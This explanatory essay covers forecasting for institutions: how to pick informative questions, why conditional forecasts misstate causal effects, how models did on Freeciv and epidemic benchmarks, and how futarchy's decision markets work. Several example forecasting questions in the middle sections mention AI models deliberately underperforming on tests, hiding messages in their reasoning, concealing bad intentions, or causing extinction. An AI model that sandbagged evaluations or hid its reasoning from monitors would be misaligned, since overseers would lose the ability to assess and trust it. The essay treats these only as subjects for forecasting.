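The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the researchers' questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The interviews also uncovered neglected subjects. One team member judged that existing questions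 fully or mostly covered only two of the 31 suggestions about whether AI systems will have the goals their makers intend.

The ninefold gain should be treated with caution for two reasons. The question about AI shutting people out scored 3.55% on average, but nearly all of that came from the one forecaster who gave it 25%. The other seven averaged about 0.5%, which is still above the best popular question's 0.28%. The popular questions were also easy to beat, because their writers were not trying to find indicators of extinction.

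Groups differ in which questions they find informative. Eleven experts who were more worried about AI than the superforecasters also rated some of the questions. A question about AI systems buying goods on their own ranked last among the 2030 questions in the superforecasters' ratings and second in the experts'. A ministry that used only one group's ratings could therefore drop a question that would have changed another group's mind.

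McCaslin and colleagues call their score "value of information", but it measures changes in belief, not in a decision as the stockpile calculation does. By their formula, the flu forecast that can be 30% or 5% removes about 14% of the ministry's uncertainty. If the stockpile cost £35 million instead of £12 million, the forecast would still remove 14%, but it would be worth nothing because even 30% is below the new 35% threshold. An institution could use conditional trees to find candidate questions, but would have to check each one against its own options.

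The method also takes a lot of work. Experts were happy to be interviewed but less willing to rate questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shortening the interviews, taking one or two questions from each, and using language models for some of the writing and filtering.

### Small questions for a big one

In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock explained that tournament questions have to be "micro" so that someone can score them, and proposed using clusters of them to address large questions. He and Peter Scoblic later developed the idea in a Foreign Affairs article, which New America's *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) presents as a way to reconcile scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting.

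They start from the principle that a clairvoyant should be able to answer a forecasting question without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails this test, while "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. "Will China threaten American interests?" also fails, though it is much closer to what a government wants to know.

Scoblic and Tetlock suggest starting with scenarios and writing questions about early signs of each one. They used four RAND scenarios for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Their questions for the triumphant scenario included whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. If the forecasts all moved toward that scenario, Washington would have reason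 to rethink its strategy before any of the events happened.

A good cluster needs questions that cover different subjects and whose answers would differ between scenarios. Suppose analysts give the triumphant scenario a 25% chance, and an event is three times as likely in that scenario as in the others. If the event happens, they should raise their estimate to 50%. A second, independent event of the same strength should raise it to 75%. But if both events result from the same economic boom, the second adds almost no evidence, and analysts who count it in full will be overconfident.

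The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version on its forecasting platform, Foretell. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) began with three scenarios for 2025 that combined US–China tensions with the fortunes of the AI industry. They broke each scenario into trends and chose measurable indicators for each trend. The indicators for tensions were trade, visas for Chinese visitors, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace.

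About 1,000 people had registered to forecast on the platform. For each measure, the researchers took the gap between the crowd's forecast and a projection of past data, and divided it by the projection's margin of uncertainty. The four results for tensions were 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the flights a tenth would have raised the average to 0.8. No forecast can show which weights are right, so the conclusion about tensions depends partly on the analysts' judgement.

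CSET's *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results* reported encouraging accuracy, but some questions stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters may already have seen part of the answer. The results also concern only the individual measures, so they don't show that the clusters pointed to the right scenario.

In a later trial, CSET used crowd forecasts to examine a disagreement about whether relations between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley would improve. It interviewed and surveyed 17 people with a stake in those relations, and divided them into optimists, who expected improvement, and pessimists, who did not. The two groups' forecasts differed clearly on public confidence in the military, large technology companies' revenue, and the value of those companies' defence contracts. Nearly 400 outside forecasters sided with the pessimists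 on all three.

The camps also disagreed about whether a stronger technology sector would improve relations. Nearly half of the optimists thought it would, and none of the pessimists did. A revenue forecast can't resolve this disagreement, because the two camps would draw different conclusions from the same figure. Splitting up the question did at least show them which part of their disagreement a forecast could address.

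### Choosing questions with ministries

CSET's researchers chose their own subjects. Working with officials is harder, but a forecast is more likely to matter if the person who asked for it has a decision to make. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, says earlier US intelligence tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and score over questions that were useful to policymakers. It recommends that the people who will use the forecasts help write the questions.

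Czech Priorities, a think tank in Prague, turned institutions' decisions into forecasting questions for a tournament that ran from October 2022 to March 2023. It worked with 16 public institutions and departments on 54 questions, about subjects such as the demand for teachers, household debt and housing for Ukrainian refugees. *Forecasting in the Czech public administration* describes the process. Staff met each partner several times to learn its needs before explaining what a forecasting question looks like. Forecasters then discussed two to four questions per subject for about three weeks, and the partner received a written report and a follow-up meeting.

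The team found fewer forecastable policy questions than it had expected. Officials kept asking about the distant future, and the staff had to work to stop nearly every question from becoming long-range. Some partners spent a lot of time refining questions, then found they could do nothing with the answers, which risked putting them off forecasting altogether. Only about a quarter of the promising contacts completed the process.

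Forecasts were most useful when they fed into analysis already under way. The think tank's best example predates the tournament. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, widely quoted estimates suggested that tens of thousands of refugees would reach the Czech Republic by the end of the year. The think tank used its forecasters' estimates to build scenarios of 300,000 and 500,000 refugees, and over 430,000 came. It included the scenarios in a joint study of how to integrate the refugees, which several ministries drew on for their housing, education and employment programmes.

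The tournament's effects were less visible. A handful of partners acted on the reports, including officials redesigning debt relief. Others said they had used the forecasts in longer-term policy work, but Czech Priorities had seen no evidence of this. There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how much difference the forecasts made.

Narrow policy questions bored or daunted many of the volunteers, and weekly participation fell from about 160 people to 40 over the six months. Using AI forecasters would avoid this drop in participation, but they can't take an official's place in the meetings where the team learned what the ministry was trying to decide.

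### Questions written by machines

Automated systems can already write forecasting questions that can be scored. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions from FutureSearch's system would need to be annulled, compared with about 8% at Metaculus. The 4% estimate comes from only 100 questions, and the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 8%. Outside forecasters who reviewed a sample of the system's questions accepted about three quarters, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed.

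These questions were meant for testing AI systems. One asked whether battery-electric cars would make up at least 6.5% of new registrations in Italy in November 2025. That is a good test question, but the answer would help only someone whose plans would change if the share crossed about 6.5%. Bosse and colleagues treated relevance to decisions as a secondary aim because it depends on who is deciding and their situation.

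Phillips, who co-wrote the paper, tried to bring the questions closer to real choices in the small trial for his public forecasting proposal. He wrote 12 broad questions about AI strategy, such as whether AI will concentrate power and wealth in very few hands. His program broke each into narrower questions, then broke those into questions that could be forecast. He picked the best three forecasting questions for each broad question and had an AI agent write ten research questions for each of the resulting 36. He then chose five of the 36 for agents to research and forecast.

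Phillips gave these as examples of good proxies, though he thought the date in the last one was probably too early. Even the good ones leave gaps:

| Broader question | Question the program wrote | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Will countries cooperate to restrict dangerous uses of AI? | Will the US and China set up a joint group to verify AI safety commitments by the end of 2027? | The group might meet and verify nothing |
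| Will AI make propaganda much more persuasive? | Will a leading peer-reviewed study published by 2029 show that interactive AI changes political beliefs more durably than static media? | Propaganda could improve without anyone running the study |
| Will researchers be able to detect an AI's hidden bad intentions before its release? | Will a technique decode messages hidden in an AI's reasoning with over 70% accuracy by 2027? | An AI could hide its intentions in other ways |

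Other attempts had more obvious faults. The program often generated questions about outdated models, or about tests on which AI systems already scored near the maximum. It sometimes added pointless conditions, such as requiring that a result come from a major AI company or one particular paper's authors. When asked whether AI will be able to work out what is ethically best before it transforms the world, the model confused that ability with an AI's obedience to human intentions, and Phillips had to redirect it to philosophy and forecasting.

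He gave the program 9 out of 10 for finding important questions and 6.5 for turning them into good forecastable ones, where 10 meant ready to use as is. These are one person's impressions of output from early 2026, and the 36 questions were his favourites, so they show the program at its best. Still, his marks suggest that the program was better at finding important questions than at finding something to measure, a step that CSET and the Czech ministries also found difficult.

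Other systems filter questions by general rules. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a system that turns research papers into questions and ranks them by importance, tractability, neglect and urgency. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) uses one prompt to have a model list four to eight sub-questions and keep those on which reasonable forecasters would disagree. Disagreement is a useful clue, but experts may disagree over whether the risk of an outbreak is 8% or 11% when the ministry's decision about the stockpile would be the same either way. A system needs the ministry's costs and options to identify such cases.

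### What resists the treatment

Some goals are too vague to turn into a forecasting question. A government that wants its economy to "remain competitive" could track exports, patents or wages and get a different answer from each. It can instead ask what it would do differently if competitiveness were falling. If it would cut a particular tax, the useful questions are about the effects of that tax. More measurement will not help if nobody can name anything the government would do differently.

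An institution can protect its own secret plans by running a forecaster on its own computers, but forecasting what others keep secret is harder. One of Phillips's questions asked whether a leading Western AI company would confirm by the end of 2027 that a model had deliberately underperformed on tests without being prompted to. A low probability could mean that such behaviour is unlikely or that a company would not disclose it, and a regulator would respond very differently to these two possibilities.

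The threshold depends on value judgements. The £100 million loss in the flu example puts a price on illness and death. If ministers thought the harm was equivalent to £150 million, the threshold would fall to 8%. With only the experts' estimate of 10% to go on, they should then buy the stockpile instead of going without it. Ministers can't work out which figure to use from better information about flu. Critics who say that forecasting comes too late to decide what matters are right about this part of the work, but writing the figure down lets other people challenge it.

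Forecasts of distant outcomes are less accurate, and feedback comes too late to correct them. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) reports that in Tetlock's early research, both specialists and generalists became less accurate as events lay further off, at rates that varied by region and subject. It adds that his data did not address whether forecasting is futile beyond three or five years.

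Forecasting early indicators partly avoids the long wait to score distant forecasts. On Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) page, the public can forecast AI-caused extinction by 2100 and four of the most informative indicators. People will be able to score the indicator forecasts within a few years, but the link between an indicator and extinction is a judgement that nobody can score until 2100. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking in 2030 whether forecasters change their minds by as much as they predicted. This would test the forecasters' consistency, but not whether the indicators warn of extinction.

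### How to test whether machines find the right questions

*CruxBench* (2026) points out that most research on AI forecasting has measured the accuracy of answers and paid little attention to whether models can pick the most informative questions. It also warns that different measures of information can rank the same questions differently, much as the ranking in the stockpile example changes with the price. A test for institutions should therefore measure changes in decisions.

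*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) is the closest work to turning decisions into questions. Its benchmark gives an AI agent a planning problem with some facts missing, and the agent can get them only by asking the person who knows them. Each problem has a mathematically best plan, so a program can calculate exactly how much any missing fact could change the decision. The benchmark also includes facts that make no difference to the plan, to catch agents that simply ask about everything. Ministries' problems are messier, and the missing facts are often about the future, so nobody knows them yet.

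A field test could use 50 real decisions due within a few months. For each one, officials would write down their options, the losses they feared and the probability at which they would switch options. The officials, an interviewer using conditional trees and an AI with access to the same files would then each write ten questions. The same forecasting system would answer all 30, and the officials would see them in random order without knowing who wrote each one.

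Researchers could then count how many forecasts from each set crossed a threshold, and estimate what each change of plan was worth. They should also record any new option or danger that officials added to their list after reading a question, since a good question can help before anyone answers it. Once the outcomes were known, they could check whether the changes had helped, although 50 decisions would give only a rough answer.

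If the AI's questions changed as many plans as the interviewer's, and those changes turned out at least as well, a ministry could get useful questions almost as cheaply as it now gets forecasts. If the AI's questions were clear and scorable, but the forecasts seldom crossed the threshold for changing a plan, the ministry would still need people who understood its decisions well enough to know what to ask.

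## Whether machines can forecast the effects of a choice

The flu stockpile calculation assumed that the drug would avert a £100 million loss. That figure is a causal forecast, an estimate of what an action would bring about, and most decisions depend on one. A finance minister considering a stimulus, for example, wants to know how it would affect unemployment. The minister could compare the chance that unemployment rises if parliament passes the stimulus with the chance that it rises if parliament doesn't. But the difference between these two conditional forecasts can misstate the size of the stimulus's effect, and even its direction.

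### How a helpful policy can look harmful

Suppose that the economy is equally likely to be good or bad next year, and that parliaments mostly pass a stimulus when it is bad (all figures are invented).

| | Bad times | Good times |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that parliament passes a stimulus | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that unemployment rises with a stimulus | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that unemployment rises without one | 60% | 20% |

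The stimulus lowers the risk by ten percentage points in either kind of year. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind is coming will nevertheless give these conditional forecasts:

- With a stimulus, 80% of years are bad, so the chance is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.
- Without one, only 20% of years are bad, so the chance is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%.

Both numbers are correct, but a minister who compared them would wrongly conclude that the stimulus adds 14 points to the risk. To find its effect, the forecaster has to weight the risks in bad and good times by the overall probability of each, regardless of what parliament does. That gives a risk of 30% with the stimulus (0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10%) and 40% without it (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%).

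The general rule is the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(Y | A, z) × P(z), summed over every z

Here Y is the outcome, A is the action, and z is a possible state of whatever influences both, in this case the economy. Writing do(A) means that somebody sets A rather than observes it. An ordinary conditional forecast uses P(z | A) in place of P(z), which causes the whole error, because news of a stimulus is evidence of a weak economy.

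The conditional forecast is the right one for someone who can't influence the choice. A bank deciding how much to set aside in case parliament passes a stimulus, for example, should use 42%. But this forecast can mislead the person making the choice, and conditional prediction markets have the same flaw.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion of damage if the US legislated a pause in training the most advanced models by the end of 2026, and how likely if it didn't. The answers were about 62% and 8%, which could be misread as meaning that a pause would make the damage eight times as likely. In its written reasoning, the model gave a pause only a 1.5% chance, on the grounds that a government so opposed to one would change its mind only after a severe shock, which would probably also cause the damage.

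Professional forecasters can misread conditional forecasts in the same way. In FAS's *Prepping for the CLIMATE TIPPING POINTS TOURNAMENT with Metaculus’ Gaia Dempsey*, Dempsey said of a climate policy tournament that conditional forecasts would make the relative value of different policies "unmistakably clear". They would do so only if forecasters accounted for everything that affects both whether a policy is adopted and the level of emissions.

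### What the formula requires

The forecaster must know the common causes and be able to forecast them, and rough knowledge may not be enough. Suppose the forecaster can't observe the state of the economy, only an indicator that matches it 80% of the time. Adjusting for the indicator gives about 39% with the stimulus and 31% without it. This shrinks the false gap from 14 points to about eight, but the stimulus still looks harmful.

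The forecaster must also judge combinations that rarely occur. In the example, bad times without a stimulus occur in one year out of ten, so the forecaster would have few past cases to learn from. And the adjustment must leave out anything the policy changes. A stimulus works largely by raising consumer spending, so a forecaster who held spending fixed would miss most of its effect.

This is easier if the forecaster knows what the decision-maker knows. If a minister who is sure that times are bad tells the forecaster so, the conditional forecasts become 50% and 60%, and the difference between them is the true effect. Once the forecaster has all the information behind the choice, it learns nothing more from the choice. So an institution has a good reason to show its forecaster the files that ministers will see, although a minister may also act on a hunch that isn't in the files.

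### Asking for the effect directly

The simplest option is to ask a machine for the causal effect of a choice, as Scott Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026. The experts he consulted at the Forecasting Research Institute were not keen on that prompt.

FutureSearch sells something close to a forecast of a choice's effects. Its conditional feature, like those of its competitors Preseen and Mantic, answers the ordinary "if" question of what is likely if something happens. FutureSearch's *Decision* documents a separate tool for choices, which compares 2 to 50 options. It gives the company's usual forecaster an extra paragraph of instructions, which say to imagine being in the room with the person deciding, treat each option as a separate hypothetical, and count everything that follows, including how other people respond. The tool uses no causal diagram or list of variables to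 adjust for.

The company says this works under four conditions: one specific person is deciding, that person supplies the background, the decision is coming soon, and it is hard to reverse. A foundation awarding a grant meets all four, but a parliament voting on a stimulus does not, because many people decide, often after months of delay, and a later vote can undo the result. *Introducing Decision Forecasts* says the tool doesn't solve the article's own example, the AI pause. Yet FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision*, a worked case in the documentation, also recommends the tool for choices by a regulator or a government. Officials would do better to follow the four stricter conditions.

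The worked case covers 18 funding proposals. One forecast is whether ControlAI, a campaign group, will have 250 sitting non-US parliamentarians listed on its campaign statements by the end of 2028. The probability was 39% with no grant, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. For the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which had a different target, full funding raised the probability only from 78% to 81%. This difference would be very useful to a funder if it were real. By 2029, people will be able to check at most one of the three forecasts for each organisation. FutureSearch bases its confidence in the tool on reading the tool's reasoning, and the accuracy record it cites is for the underlying forecaster.

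According to Alexander, the institute's experts suggest a more systematic approach, forecasting many branches and combining them. For example, the forecaster could consider who wins an election, whether the economy was already weak, and whether the country was at war. If the outcome still changes when only the election result does, the difference is causal. This is the adjustment formula with more variables. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, so comparing two options would take 2,048 forecasts, or about $4,000 to $10,000 at FutureSearch's high-effort prices. The forecaster would also have to estimate how likely each combination was.

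No human team would attempt that. Even the 33 questions behind Schwarz's forecast of Claude Fable's return were too many for a person or a crowd to answer well, according to *World modeling the US vs Anthropic standoff on Claude Fable*. But adding branches doesn't protect a forecast against an unlisted cause that affects several branches at once. Alexander says that at least one company tries something like this method and that there are no studies of how well it works.

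### Replaying a game with one change

According to Alexander, about a year before his November article the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, as if they didn't fully grasp the concept, but he gives no figures. The experts he spoke to expected gradual rather than sudden improvement. They thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and would not guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person.

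The institute used Freeciv to measure causal forecasts. Freeciv is a free version of the strategy game Civilization in which software-controlled civilizations build cities, trade and fight. Researchers save a game, give a model a written report on the game's state and ask what will happen. They can then let the game continue, reload the save, change one thing and run it again to see what would have happened otherwise, which is impossible with real history.

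A pilot in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) tested nine models on a game in which the researchers switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. For all nine, including a description of the change brought the average forecast closer to what happened in the altered game. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a meaningless "if" clause. Its score was 0.360 when they described the real switch to a republic, which is worse than always answering 50%. Both results can hold if the change makes the game so much harder to predict that forecasts are still bad even though describing the change improves them a little.

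Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger version in October, with 11 models and 475 Freeciv worlds. They edited saved games in 11 ways, such as changing a civilization's treasury, its attitude to a neighbour or the frequency of disasters. They also made placebo edits, which should have had almost no effect. Their main measure compares the predicted effect with the real one:

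score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the real effects)

If an edit adds 100 gold, a forecast of 100 scores 1, a forecast of no effect scores 0, and a forecast of 250 scores −0.5.

In the main setting, all 11 models scored below zero, so always predicting "no effect" would have beaten them. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine scored below −0.3. Ten of the 11 did better than chance at predicting whether a quantity would go up or down, but they badly misjudged how far. Between 17% and 35% of the predictions with the right direction were more than twice the true size. The models also changed their forecasts about as much after placebo edits as after real ones.

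 A ministry comparing ten policies, several of them useless, could get ten forecasts of sizeable effects.

Knowledge of how the game world works made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own and 0.13 with software tools and a manual of the game's rules and of patterns from 447 other worlds. No ministry has such a manual for its national economy. Even a forecaster with perfect knowledge could expect only about 0.39, because luck also differs between runs.

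Skill at ordinary forecasting was a poor guide to skill at forecasting effects. GLM-5.3 was the best model at predicting how a game would develop if left alone, but ranked eighth of 11 at predicting the direction of an edit's effect. Li and colleagues also had four models advise a game-playing agent. Kimi K3 was the best of the four at ordinary forecasting, but the agent scored lower with Kimi K3's advice than when it reviewed its own plans, and higher with advice from Sol or Opus. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to choose a policy adviser by its rank in ordinary forecasting.

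### The November results

The institute's newest paper, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), improves the scoring by replaying each saved game 1,000 times. Researchers can then compare a forecast with how often the event happens instead of with a single outcome.

In a test based on eight Freeciv games, 24 models made a forecast, learned one true fact about what happened later and forecast again. Nobody intervened in the games, so this tested conditional forecasts rather than forecasts of the effects of a choice. Where the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the move so badly that, on average, the new forecasts were no better than the old. None of the models beat a baseline that ignored the fact and used the frequency of similar events in other games. They had also lost to such a baseline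 on comparable questions without an added fact, so the results are clearer evidence that they understand Freeciv poorly than that they are especially weak at conditional forecasting.

The paper's causal test used an epidemic simulator. Models read about an outbreak among 5,000 simulated people and forecast new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of them received a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. This is the best evidence so far that language models can forecast the effect of an action, but it was an easy case because the prompt gave the vaccine's effectiveness and the disease's properties. In the version without a vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat the textbook equations for an epidemic.

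Neither paper tested the specialised systems that match superforecasters. Lee and colleagues mostly ran their models on the lowest reasoning setting, so a good scaffold might do considerably better. However, *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models forecast some kinds of time series worse.

Alexander argues that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in games and in life, even though life is harder to predict. There is some evidence that errors in games carry over to life. When models gave an outcome a 25% chance of exceeding a given level, it did so 56% of the time in Freeciv forecasts made 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time in forecasts of historical US measles cases made 20 weeks ahead. But these were ordinary forecasts, and nobody has yet shown that errors about the effects of a choice carry over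 in the same way.

### Why a real policy can hardly be scored

If parliament passes a stimulus, nobody can observe what the next year's unemployment would have been without it. According to Lee and colleagues, Tetlock and others pointed out this difficulty in 2017 and described forecasts about policies as the ones that matter most to decision-makers. In the same year, a US intelligence research agency proposed scoring forecasters on replayed games of Civilization.

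Scoring only the branch that happens leaves the other untested, and it can also reward misleading forecasts. Suppose two forecasters don't know whether times will be good or bad. One gives the conditional forecasts, 42% and 28%, and the other gives the true effects, 30% and 40%. Over many such years, the first would average a Brier score of 0.223 and the second 0.237. Lower is better, so the first would win even though its numbers would mislead the minister. A company that trained its system on such scores would teach it to give conditional forecasts instead of true effects.

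If parliament decided by tossing a coin, the order would reverse, with 0.239 for the first forecaster and 0.225 for the second. Randomising removes the link between the state of the economy and the choice, so the conditional and causal forecasts become the same.

### What can stand in for a score

Randomised trials are therefore the best substitute. A foundation could draw lots among proposals of similar merit, and a government could introduce a training scheme in randomly chosen towns first. Forecasters would predict the size of the effect before anyone saw the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 30% to 40%, a foundation would need about 350 funded projects and 350 unfunded ones, so FutureSearch's 18 proposals were too few for such a test. Governments also can't randomise some policies, such as a national stimulus. A trial in a few towns would miss the stimulus's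 effects on interest rates and national prices.

Replayable simulations allow any number of tests, but the simulated world is much simpler than the real one. They are most useful for cheaply finding faults, such as forecasts that change in response to placebo edits.

Officials can run consistency checks without waiting for outcomes. One check is whether the two conditional forecasts in the stimulus example average to the overall chance that unemployment rises. The misleading pair passes, because 0.5 × 42% + 0.5 × 28% = 35%. A better check is to ask the system for the stimulus's causal effect in bad times, in good times and overall. If it says the stimulus cuts the risk by ten points in both bad and good times but raises it by 14 points overall, it has reported the difference between the conditional forecasts as the overall causal effect. Officials can also add an irrelevant detail to a proposal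 and see whether the forecast changes. These checks catch some bad forecasters, but a system that predicted no effect from any policy would pass them all.

### What would settle the matter

Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute expects better measurements from a new benchmark within a few months. The most informative design would ask superforecasters and the best specialised systems ordinary, conditional and causal questions about the same worlds. Changing some of the simulator's rules would show whether a system can reason about an unfamiliar world or relies on what it has read about the game.

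Decisive evidence would have to come from real policies. Researchers could collect a few hundred randomised trials with unpublished results in health, education, employment and policing. Machines, subject experts and officials would each forecast the size of every effect, with the average effect of similar past programmes as a baseline forecast. If the machines predicted effect sizes more accurately than the baseline across these fields, that would justify using them to choose between programmes of the kind that governments can test. Predicting only the direction of effects would not be enough, because most programmes that reach a trial have supporters who already expect them to help.

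For a one-off national policy such as a stimulus, researchers can test most parts of the forecast separately. They can score forecasts of whether a downturn is coming, and check forecasts of unemployment in downturns, with and without a stimulus, against the records of many countries. They can't score the assumption that the forecaster has left out no important cause of both the stimulus and unemployment. Economists who know how such policies come about would have to examine that assumption case by case, and the forecaster would have to list the causes it had allowed for so that they could look for any it missed.

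## Markets that decide policy, with AI traders

Economists who vet a forecast of a policy's effects have little to lose if they approve a bad one. Robin Hanson proposes instead letting people bet money on those effects and having the government adopt whichever policies the market prices indicate will work best. This system, which he calls futarchy, relies on decision markets, in which each option has its own prediction market and trades count only if the decision-maker takes that option. Most policy questions are too dull to attract enough traders, but AI systems could make up the shortfall. However, an institution with access to such systems could also ask them for forecasts directly, without a market.

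### From a bill to a price

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2007) argues that democracies often adopt policies that informed people already know to be bad. He thinks markets are better at collecting what those people know, and notes that betting markets beat major polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on US presidential elections. Under futarchy, the system he proposes, voters would still choose the goals, and traders would judge which policies achieve them.

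Elected representatives would define the goal as a number that an agency can measure afterwards. Hanson calls it GDP+, because it could start as GDP and later include health, leisure, the environment and happiness. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he describes how a bill would become law. With invented prices, it might go like this:

1. A campaign group pays a $1 million fee to propose a subsidy for research, with the decision due on 1 June. If the bill passes, the group wins $10 million.
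2. An exchange opens an "adopt" market and a "reject" market. Both trade a contract that will pay one cent for each point on a welfare index, which runs from 0 to 100 and which the agency will publish in ten years.
3. On 1 June, the contract's average price is 62 cents in the adopt market and 58 cents in the reject market. The gap between buyers' and sellers' offers averages one cent.
4. Because 62 is more than 58 plus 1, the bill becomes law.
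5. The exchange cancels every trade in the reject market and refunds the money. Trades in the adopt market stand.

| Trade | Result if the index reaches 65 | Result if the index reaches 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana bought 1,000 adopt contracts at 60 cents | Gains $50 | Loses $50 |
| Ben sold Ana those contracts | Loses $50 | Gains $50 |
| Cara bought 1,000 reject contracts at 57 cents | Refund | Refund |

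The four-cent gap is the traders' estimate that the subsidy will raise the index by four points. As with other forecasts of a real policy's effects, nobody will learn whether the estimate was right. Hanson accepts this, but argues that traders would still have good incentives to estimate well.

Few people would leave cash in a bet for ten years, so Hanson suggests that traders stake shares in an index fund, which keep earning a return. To guard against a badly drafted goal, he would add two markets on welfare as parliament will define it a year later. The bill would fail if those prices favoured rejection.

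Hanson wants the prices to bind the government because he expects voters, and therefore politicians, to ignore advice. That would be one way to address the long neglect of good forecasts, but voters would still have to be persuaded to adopt the system. Hanson concedes that voters may not care much whether policies work, and calls this a "huge and perhaps fatal flaw".

He would start with companies. A firm's charter could require the board to dismiss its chief executive if the shares traded clearly higher in a "dismiss" market than in a "keep" market. A central bank could then try three markets each week, one each for raising, lowering and holding interest rates.

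### Paying people to trade

A trader who knows something useful can profit from it only if somebody takes the other side of the bet. Hanson expects important decisions to attract enough traders, because people with an interest in the outcome will try to move the price and others will profit by trading against them. A market on a minor decision, such as whether to resurface a particular road, would probably attract nobody.

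The usual remedy is a subsidised program called a market maker, which will always trade. In Hanson's logarithmic version, a trader who moves the probability of an event from p to q receives b × ln(q/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. A negative amount is a loss. The sponsor chooses b, and a larger b makes the price harder to move.

Suppose b is $1,000 and a trader moves the price from 50% to 80%. The trader gains $470 if the event happens and loses $916 if it doesn't. If 80% is the right probability, the trader gains $193 on average, which the sponsor pays for the better forecast.

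When several people trade in turn, their payments add up to what one trader would have received for moving the price from its opening to its closing value. A yes-or-no market that opens at 50% can therefore cost the sponsor at most $1,000 × ln 2, or about $693, however many people trade. The sponsor loses that much only if the traders become certain and are right.

A simple decision market uses two such markets, but the sponsor cancels one of them, so the most the sponsor can lose is still $693. A government that made 10,000 decisions this way could lose up to $6.9 million.

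### When the price reflects something other than the policy

Conditional markets share the flaw in the stimulus forecasts, where news of a stimulus was evidence of a weak economy. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives the example of Tesla's board considering whether to dismiss Elon Musk. Suppose a new chief executive would do slightly better, but traders have heard a rumour that the board's chair hates Musk and might wreck the company to destroy his wealth. Dismissing Musk would suggest that the rumour was true, so the shares would trade low in the "dismiss" market even though dismissing him would help.

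Letting the prices decide stops the chair's motives from affecting the choice, but Dynomight argues that it creates another distortion. Suppose an organiser runs a market on each of two coins, flips the coin with the higher market price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancels the other market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails.

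If traders expect to learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes, they should pay almost $1 for it now, which gives B the higher price even though it is the worse coin. If B always lands heads, its price will stay high and they will be paid. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get a refund.

Bolton Bailey ran this experiment, and traders did bid coin B far above coin A. But the prices were correct by the time the market closed, after he had revealed what coin B was. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that the bias appears only when people learn something between setting prices and deciding. A government could avoid it by deciding at a fixed time, with no chance for news to arrive between the last trades and the decision.

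In another version of Dynomight's example, the timing isn't fixed. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser flips a coin and a 1 in 30 chance that coin B's nature becomes public. The flip and the revelation are equally likely to come first, so a contract on coin B is worth about 74 cents, well above coin A's 60. If the flip comes first, the organiser flips coin B, the worse coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but coin B's contract would be worth more than coin A's even if coin B's chance of heads were just above 43%. The mistake could therefore lower the chance of heads by up to 17 points.

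Hanson agrees that nobody should rely on such prices, and offers several remedies:

- People who know what the decision-maker knows could trade. The prices would then already include any hidden information, but ministers could profit from decisions that they control. Hanson's earlier paper would at least make company insiders trade under their own names.
- The government could add a "wait" option and hold a new market before each possible decision date. This would need many more markets, which cheap AI traders could make affordable.
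- It could make some decisions at random and count only the bets on those. This removes the bias, as the coin toss did in the stimulus example, but it means sometimes taking the worse option.

Dynomight proves that changing the payouts can't fix the problem. If low prices cancel the bets, two traders can disagree about what would happen in the cancelled cases and still expect the same payments. No payout rule can then get both to reveal their different beliefs about the policy's overall chance of success.

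Hanson's remedies change when or how the government decides, so the proof does not rule them out. He and Dynomight disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, but would treat their prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to be viewed with suspicion.

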